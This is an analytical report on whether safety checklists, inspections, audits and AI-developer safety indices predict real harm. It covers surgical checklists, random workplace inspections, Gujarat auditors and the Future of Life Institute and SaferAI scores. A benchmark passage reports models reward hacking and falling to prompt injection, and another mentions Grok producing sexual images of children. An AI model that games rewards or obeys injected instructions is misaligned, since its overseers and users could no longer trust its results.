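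The falls in complications in the eight-hospital study and in Norway were statistically significant, but only the eight-hospital study found a significant fall in deaths. In Ontario neither change was significant. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but not a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, about 64 fewer people died among the 106,370 patients treated afterwards.

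The Norwegian trial is the only one of the three with random assignment, but it randomised only five specialties, and its statistical tests treated thousands of operations as if they were independent. The mix of patients also changed. Orthopaedic operations, which have few complications, made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% of those where staff completed it. The effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and time.

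A systematic review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, criticises the trial for leaving out operations where staff did not comply. The trial's headline complication rate of 11.5% does exclude them, but Haugen and colleagues also report the 12.4% in the table, which counts every operation. The two figures imply a rate of about 15% for the 820 operations without a full checklist. This is well below the 19.9% recorded in the trial before each specialty adopted the checklist, so something other than completing the checklist probably accounts for part of the improvement.

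The review also describes a trial in India by Chaudhary and co-authors, who randomised 700 patients individually. Deaths fell significantly but the total complication rate did not, the reverse of the Norwegian result. The staff knew which group each patient was in, and working with the checklist may have changed how they treated patients in the control group.

### Reported use and real use

Ontario's patients were at lower risk than those in the eight-hospital study, but this explains little of the difference in results. About six in ten were day cases, compared with one in ten in the eight-hospital study, and a checklist can't prevent many deaths among people having minor operations. However, the death rate among Ontario's inpatients did not fall significantly either (1.71% to 1.58%).

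A likelier explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. The province's hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, questions these figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations.

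In Norway, nurses recorded full use in 73% of operations. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) looked more closely at three of the specialties. The nurses were also reporting on their own teams, but members of the project team had stood in the operating rooms to give advice, met the surgical teams after two weeks and two months, and put completion rates on posters outside. An index that scored hospitals on reported use would have given Ontario 98 points and Norway 73, although complications fell much further in Norway.

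However, no one has shown that poor use of the checklist caused the Ontario result. Staff in the other two studies may have worked more carefully because they knew about the project (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but every team knew that its hospital had joined a safety programme. Hospitals where outcomes improve are also more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals, and any of the six that improved could have published its result as evidence that the checklist worked.

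People who had led the checklist's adoption in Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would do patients a disservice. The dispute mattered in practice because Accreditation Canada had made the checklist a required practice in 2011. Both sides could be partly right, since a checklist may help when teams go through it properly, even if requiring hospitals to report using one does little.

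Even direct records of checklist use can predict outcomes poorly. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps and calculated the share of patients who received all six. That share rose from 34% to 57% overall, but the hospitals where it rose most were not the ones where complications fell most. At one hospital it stayed at 94% while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another it stayed at zero while complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop at any hospital.

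Staff at this second hospital raised the share of eligible patients who got antibiotics on time from 30% to 96%. But they never did the formal airway check, so the all-six measure stayed at zero. Across the eight hospitals, the rise in this measure and the fall in complications correlate at about −0.4. With so few hospitals that could easily be chance, but it illustrates how an all-or-nothing score can miss the one change that matters.

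The 2019 Norwegian analysis also leaves much of the benefit unexplained. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, while the share of patients who got antibiotics before the cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. If the additional 8.6% of patients had an average risk, and early antibiotics prevented every one of their infections, the infection rate would have fallen by

0.086 × 7.4 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

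The actual fall was 3.8 points. The checklist may have worked mostly in ways that nobody measured, such as getting nurses and surgeons to talk, or the change in patients may have caused part of the fall. Werner and colleagues found a similar gap in their heart attack data, where the measured treatments accounted for only about a third of the difference in deaths.

### Workplaces that inspectors chose at random

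Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces are more dangerous than average, so inspections look harmful in a simple comparison with uninspected workplaces. A before-and-after study makes inspections look helpful, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that matching or regression can give highly inaccurate estimates in this setting.

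California's safety agency also chose some workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to Claims Journal (2012), the workplaces were single-site businesses in high-injury industries such as woodworking, and the inspections took place between 1996 and 2006.

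The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his co-authors found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival, and that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years. Underreporting of minor injuries seems unlikely to explain these results, because serious injuries account for most of the cost. Hiding minor injuries should have reduced costs by a smaller percentage than the number of injuries, but costs fell by a larger percentage.

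A 9.4% reduction is well worth having, but it would be nearly invisible in an index. Consider a checklist item for having had a random inspection, which half of all firms meet. If the standard deviation of injury rates is half their average, the strength of the correlation between the item and the injury rate is

0.094 × 0.5 / 0.5 ≈ 0.09

An analyst would need nearly 900 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if each firm's true injury rate were known. A weak correlation between a practice and accidents is therefore poor evidence that the practice doesn't work.

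The California experiment tested whole inspections, including any orders and fines that followed, so it can't show which part reduced injuries. Some evidence comes from a RAND study of a California rule that requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. According to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*, the rule's overall effect was real but not very large, and the study's lead author, John Mendeloff, thought this was mainly because inspectors often read only the document.

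When inspectors looked further and cited employers for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections and did not choose these businesses at random, so some of the fall may be recovery from a bad year. The finding still fits the Ontario result, since in both cases an authority asked for a safety procedure and mostly checked the paperwork.

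### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission's unannounced hospital surveys allow a different kind of test because hospitals don't choose the week. In *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, Barnett and colleagues used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare patients admitted during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

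Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, a difference of 18 deaths per 10,000 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The number of admissions hardly changed, so hospitals do not seem to have turned patients away while the surveyors were there.

The improvement did not show up in most of the things that inspectors look for, and rates of pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests did not change. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the improvement did not seem directly related to inspectors' main concerns, such as hospital infections, and that the researchers thought general vigilance might explain it. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), co-author Anupam Jena calls a survey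 "an enormous fire drill". If vigilance is the cause, a score made up of the inspected items would not measure what reduced deaths.

The effect was also temporary, which is a problem for any score based on an announced visit or on how staff behave while inspectors are watching. A survey takes about a week and happens every 18 to 36 months, so it covers one week in every 78 to 156. AcademyHealth notes that hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness". Inspectors then see staff making more effort than they do when most patients are treated.

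An inspection can hide differences between hospitals because careless ones have more room to improve during the visit. For example, if staff at one hospital normally follow the hand-washing rules 85% of the time and staff at another 55%, the figures might rise to 93% and 90% with inspectors on the ward. The gap would shrink from 30 points to three, and a small scoring error could put the worse hospital ahead. The inspection result would still indicate whether staff know the rules, but not whether they usually follow them.

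Healthcare Dive also reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could avoid 3,600 deaths if they kept up this vigilance all year. That may be optimistic, since people find it hard to stay alert for long. The effect of the California inspections lasted much longer, possibly because they led to physical changes, such as guards on saws, that keep working after the inspector leaves.

### Auditors in Gujarat

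Inspection scores also depend on whether the inspector wants to find problems. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits by private firms, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

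The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

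Under the old system, many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates, which are fine particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit. The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. If every violation that the auditors reported was real, the share of supposedly compliant factories that actually broke the limit was

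(59 − 7) / (100 − 7) ≈ 56%

A factory picked at random had a 59% chance of exceeding the pollution limit, and one with a clean audit had a 56% chance. The audits therefore barely helped the regulator identify which factories exceeded the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. This suggests that the false readings came from the auditors' incentives, not from poor equipment or training.

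The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the factories under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity or close it, and it kept such penalties mainly for extreme cases. Where no one acts on the readings, more honest audits might not reduce pollution.

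The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Central payment may do little if the factory can still choose its auditor, and random assignment may do little if nobody checks the auditor's work. The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to get used to the back-checks. The study therefore gives a government no evidence that adopting only the cheapest part of the package would work.

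### Frequent harms and known remedies

These experiments were possible partly because the harm was common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a practice that halves the accident rate, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 46 accidents in the comparison group, assuming that accidents are independent and the two groups are the same size. At the death rate in the eight-hospital study, that means about 3,000 operations per group, which a few hospitals can perform within a year. If each site has a disaster once a century on average, each group needs 4,600 years of operation, or 46 years at 100 sites. Researchers can count smaller failures instead, but only where these have the same causes as the disasters. At BP's refineries, slips and explosions had different causes.

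The people who designed these practices also knew what they were trying to prevent and how. Earlier trials had shown that antibiotics given at the right time reduce surgical infections by a third to almost nine-tenths, so the checklist only had to get teams to do something that already worked. Inspectors in California likewise knew that unguarded blades injure hands. Where the hazards are new, a team can complete every item on a list and still miss the hazard that causes an accident. Better compliance also won't help much if no one has found a remedy yet.

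The results on honesty probably carry over to other fields more easily than the effect sizes, because auditors in most fields have a reason to please whoever hires them. Anyone proposing audits of AI developers also has to decide who chooses and pays the auditor. But the back-checks in Gujarat also depended on a legal limit and a standard way to measure smoke, so a second technician could measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong.

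## How indices of AI developers are built and how far they agree

Unlike Gujarat's technicians, people who grade AI developers rarely have a physical measurement to check, so they work mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI publish some of the most detailed grades, but they read different material and score it differently.

### Nine companies and 37 indicators

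The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of that index. It sorts 37 checklist items, which the institute calls indicators, into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
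- Safety Frameworks (4) covers how a company's framework deals with identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans for controlling very capable systems, monitoring of a company's own use of its models, and safety research.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers published system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), incident reporting, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

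The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains closest to their own field. They had no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give outside testing far more weight than rewards for reporting flaws. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

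| Company | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
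| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scorecard seems to round letter grades down. OpenAI's score of 2.28 gets a C because it is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the previous edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a fall of 0.03 points lowered its grade. The institute still describes the 2.28 as a C+ in one place in its text, which suggests that the difference means little.

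Equal averaging gives each domain a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Nobody outside the panel knows how reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain, but if they weighted them equally, each of the four governance indicators would count for about 4.2% of the overall score and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for about 1.7%.

### What the institute cannot check

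The Future of Life Institute can't verify individual company claims, and it assumes that official reports are true. It also struggles to distinguish companies that do little from those that disclose little. Its index doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. A developer with weak protection could therefore score well, like the earlier hypothetical developer that scored 95 out of 100 with the same gap.

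Cooperation with the institute also affects the score, since one indicator records whether a company answered the survey. The five that did, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answers also give reviewers something to credit. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject this policy position and still test its models thoroughly.

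Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It releases models that anyone can download and modify. The objection is partly fair for an indicator such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour), since Mistral can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. But that lack of control is also a risk, so it isn't obvious that a safety index should ignore it. The objection also doesn't explain Mistral's F for Risk Assessment, because a developer can test an open model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

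### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks using only the frameworks' text. An earlier SaferAI rating had used everything a company published, which favoured large companies that publish a lot. In the newer study, they scored each framework on 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the item and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk). Within each dimension, they weighted the criteria by their own view of how much each matters.

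Total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are not surprising for companies that have only recently begun to write frameworks. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so the median company could gain 36 of the 82 points it lacks by copying practices already in use. It could gain the most on governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. On risk analysis, such a framework would score only 39%, perhaps because researchers are still developing some of the methods required.

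A firm promise such as "we will pause" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider pausing". This is sensible for a study of accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to a vague promise. But a company can still score well for having a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an outside audit even if it picks an incompetent auditor.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the median company's score from 18% to 54% could make a substantial difference to safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They are right to state this assumption, because their study has no data on harm to test it.

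SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a technology company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. The results also cover an old version of Anthropic's framework, version 2.2 from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

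### Three other ways to score developers

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores developers on many safety practices besides their frameworks. He last updated it in September 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only disclosure. Exame reported that companies' transparency on the index fell from 58 to 40 points. Companies could be hiding worse practices, or they could be doing the same things as before and publishing less about them.

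Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's rubric grades a framework from A to F on each criterion. They did not apply it to any company's framework, so there is no ranking to compare with the others. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That is plausible, but a long and detailed framework could meet many separate criteria and still be badly designed as a whole.

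### How far the rankings agree

Only five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index. The table also includes the index's previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), because it is closer in time to the frameworks that SaferAI scored. The letters are the institute's grades for Safety Frameworks alone.

| Company | SaferAI | Institute, December 2025 | Frameworks | Institute, July 2026 | Frameworks |
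|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | C+ | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | C+ | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | D+ | 0.65 | D |

With the July 2026 edition, the only difference in order is that SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. The rank correlation, which compares positions instead of scores, is 0.90 with that edition and 0.70 with the December edition. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this well about 4% and 12% of the time, respectively, so the evidence that the indices agree is decent but limited. The indices agree better than most of the commercial governance ratings that Daines and colleagues compared.

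Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking is also tiny. Meta averages 21.25% across the four published dimension scores, and Google DeepMind averages 20.5%. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising Google DeepMind from 25% to 50% on two of them would close the gap. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment (27% against 20%), and Meta scores higher on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the rest split evenly, Google DeepMind would rank above Meta.

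Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in what the indices measure. Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other indices also give credit for research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind is stronger. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

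This can't be the full explanation, because the institute's reviewers also preferred Google DeepMind when they graded frameworks alone. In December 2025 they gave it a C+ and Meta a D+, although SaferAI had scored the two almost equally. The reviewers may have disagreed with SaferAI about how much discretionary wording matters, or their opinion of each company's wider record may have influenced the grades. By July 2026, after both companies had updated their frameworks, the grades were closer, at C and C-.

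### Shared evidence

The institute's Safety Frameworks domain depends on SaferAI for its indicators and underlying evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring. The institute's Existential Safety domain builds on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

For ESG ratings, Berg and his co-authors found that 94% of the disagreement came from what raters included and what evidence they used. When two indices share both, their agreement mostly shows that two groups judged the same material similarly. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers might well have missed it too. The disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta is therefore more informative than the agreement over Anthropic and OpenAI. It suggests that judgement alone can move a company by a full letter grade.

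A single framework grade can also combine opposite judgements. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the edition where reviewers found its framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. In the same edition, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The company had replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. Because the grade averages these judgements, a reader learns little from it about whether Anthropic will pause.

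### Agreement between editions

The top three companies have kept the same order since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and Anthropic's score has barely changed (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66). Scores in the two latest editions correlate at 0.96 across the eight companies rated in both, mostly because of the large gap between the top three and the other five.

Among the other five, the rank correlation between December 2025 and July 2026 is only 0.10. All five scored between 0.98 and 1.17 in December, so small changes could reorder them. xAI fell from first to fourth in this group, while Meta rose from third to first. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December and back down to 0.47.

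Some of these changes are probably real. For instance, Meta published a fuller framework, and xAI stopped answering the survey. But the institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the last two editions, and readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the change came from these additions and how much from what companies did. The index is reliable enough to place Anthropic above xAI, but less reliable for comparing companies in the lower half.

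### Agreement between reviewers

Independent scores of the same company would be the best evidence of reliability, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages and keeps individual grades confidential. A few comments show that reviewers disagreed. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for example, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. Reviewers could give a low or a middling grade for the same lack of information, depending on how they interpret it.

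An invented example shows why the spread matters. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain. After allowing for reviewers who are strict with everyone, their grades for any one company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If a reviewer's generosity towards a company in one domain says nothing about the next, the standard error of its overall score is

0.7 / √(4 × 6) ≈ 0.14

If the same four people grade every domain, and each is equally generous to the company in all six, it is

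0.7 / √4 = 0.35

The difference between two companies' scores then has a standard error of about 0.20 in the better case and 0.49 in the worse one. Z.ai's lead of 0.23 over xAI could easily be chance in either case. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta is more than three standard errors in the better case but only 1.4 in the worse one. The institute could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the range of grades for each domain, without names.

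SaferAI's procedure also doesn't measure how reliable its scores are. One researcher gave the first scores for three dimensions and a second did the same for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team kept revising them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed many mistakes, but the reviewers started from existing scores, so their agreement doesn't show how closely two people would agree if each scored a framework from scratch. Because SaferAI publishes its criteria and reasons, another team could test this by having new graders score the same twelve frameworks without seeing the original scores, then comparing the results.

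### Removing one domain

The institute's overall score combines practice measures with Current Harms, which the Future of Life Institute describes as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Anyone who wants to test whether practices predict harm has to take this domain out. The institute publishes only letters for the domains, but its overall scores narrow down the answer. If S is a company's overall score and H its score for Current Harms, the average of the other five domains is

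(6S − H) / 5

Assuming that scores are rounded down to the nearest letter grade, an F means that H is at least 0 but below 0.7, and a C- means that it is at least 1.7 but below 2.0. The table uses these limits.

| Company | Published score | Current Harms grade | Score without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.59–2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95–2.01 |
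| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 1.38–1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 0.64–0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

xAI moves from seventh to about fifth. The ranges overlap, so it could still be behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it would be ahead of both if its Current Harms score were below about 0.3. That seems likely, because reviewers criticised xAI severely in this domain over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children.

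The top four companies stay in the same order. Google DeepMind has a better grade than Meta in all six domains, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta only on Current Harms, and that domain would have to count for more than about 40% of the total for either company to overtake Meta.

Current Harms, the domain closest to recording harm, also agrees least with the rest of the index. When the letter grades are converted back to numbers, its correlation with the average of the other five domains is 0.74, while the same calculation for each of the other domains gives between 0.91 and 0.99. The grades are rounded and cover nine companies, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud account for much of the difference. The higher correlations may partly reflect a halo effect, since the same reviewers can grade several domains.

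### Benchmarks and past incidents inside the score

Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are results from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks that testers give to a model, for instance to see whether it refuses harmful requests. Another three track safeguards, such as watermarks that identify a model's output. The two newest cover military use and major safety incidents, including how the company responded.

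The incident indicator makes the score partly circular as a predictor, as in Leapfrog's hospital grades, though the circular part is probably smaller here. Even if Current Harms recorded only past incidents, and the six domains varied equally and were uncorrelated, the overall score would correlate with those incidents at 1 / √6, or about 0.41, compared with 0.71 in the hospital example. This figure is only an illustration, because the real domains are highly correlated and incidents are only one of nine indicators.

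Reviewers also don't seem to have applied every indicator evenly. The institute notes that several of the nine companies pursue military work, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have lost marks for something that didn't lower its competitors' scores.

Benchmarks test the model itself, which brings them closer to harm than a written policy, but they do not measure outcomes because nobody is harmed in a test. The results depend on which prompts the testers chose and how well those prompts represent what people do with the model. For example, a benchmark may consist of single requests, while a lawsuit over a suicide may concern months of conversation. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and several pointed out that models with strong benchmark scores had been involved in serious harm. The Future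 of Life Institute accepts this and treats benchmark results as a minimum.

Results can also differ greatly from one benchmark to another. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model. Part of this contrast may come from differences between the two Gemini models rather than between the benchmarks. Google's place in a ranking of developers would therefore depend heavily on which of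 its models were tested and on which benchmark.

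## AI index scores against companies' later conduct and incidents

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether AI developers' index scores correlate with the harm their systems later cause. Stelling and colleagues assume such a link but do not test it. There is more evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Keeping them matters because a written rule can prevent accidents only if staff follow it, although a company could keep every promise and still cause harm.

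### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

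In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked the four of these companies it covers in nearly the same order. Its grades were 2.67 for Anthropic, 2.31 for OpenAI, 2.08 for Google DeepMind and 1.10 for Meta. But two random rankings of four companies would agree at least this well about 17% of the time. The evidence on conduct is also a year older than the grades, so it can't show that the index predicts conduct.

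Both scores also depend heavily on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no documentation, whatever the company was doing in private. Eleven companies got nothing for protecting their models from theft, where secrecy may be part of the protection. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, since eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

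Some of the high marks are also weak evidence about conduct. Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92.2%, but many got full marks only because they make no audio or image models. Meta got a mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them.

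Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. With only two possible scores, they would often agree by chance. If each gave a mark as often as the final scores do, chance agreement would be about 50.2%, and the agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) is

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The agreement is moderate by the usual standards, although Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The final scores are probably more reliable, because the team discussed each disagreement.

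### The Seoul deadline and Grok 4

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the frameworks were due before a summit in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve companies that have published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the other eight failed to honour their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among those without a framework.

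Just after the February 2025 deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta and xAI have now published frameworks, so they pass a test of publication alone but fail the stricter test of having done everything they promised by the deadline.

Seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 index signed the Seoul commitments. Five of those seven have published safety frameworks, and Z.ai and Mistral have not. If each company that published is paired with each that didn't, the one that published has the higher index score in nine of the ten pairs. The exception is xAI (0.65), which scores below Z.ai (0.88). This agreement between index scores and publication is partly circular, because the Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks as one of the index's six domains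 and also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments.

xAI's record shows how conduct and score can move in different directions. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the report on safety testing that developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. In the institute's next edition, in December 2025, xAI scored 1.17 and came fourth of eight, just ahead of Meta.

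In April 2026 xAI did publish a card for a later model, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Three months later its score had fallen to 0.65. The institute had other reasons to mark xAI down, and one reviewer still found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. But the total would have misled anyone using it to judge whether xAI had become more willing to publish safety tests.

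### Weaker pledges and an unchanged score

A promise to stop developing a model is probably the most expensive promise in a safety framework to keep. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

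Three of these companies had the best scores in December 2025, while Meta came sixth of eight. This doesn't show that high scores predict broken promises, because companies without a framework have no framework pledges to weaken. Four of the five index companies with frameworks retreated, so there is little variation for scores to predict. Some of the retreats also came before the December grades.

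*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a finer measure by comparing each commitment across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The table adds up Zhu's counts for the five developers that are also in the index.

| Company | Index score, December 2025 | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Commitments strengthened | Share weakened, removed or moved |
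|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 103 | 14 | 88% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 23 | 17 | 58% |
| xAI | 1.17 | 43 | 23 | 65% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 11 | 13 | 46% |

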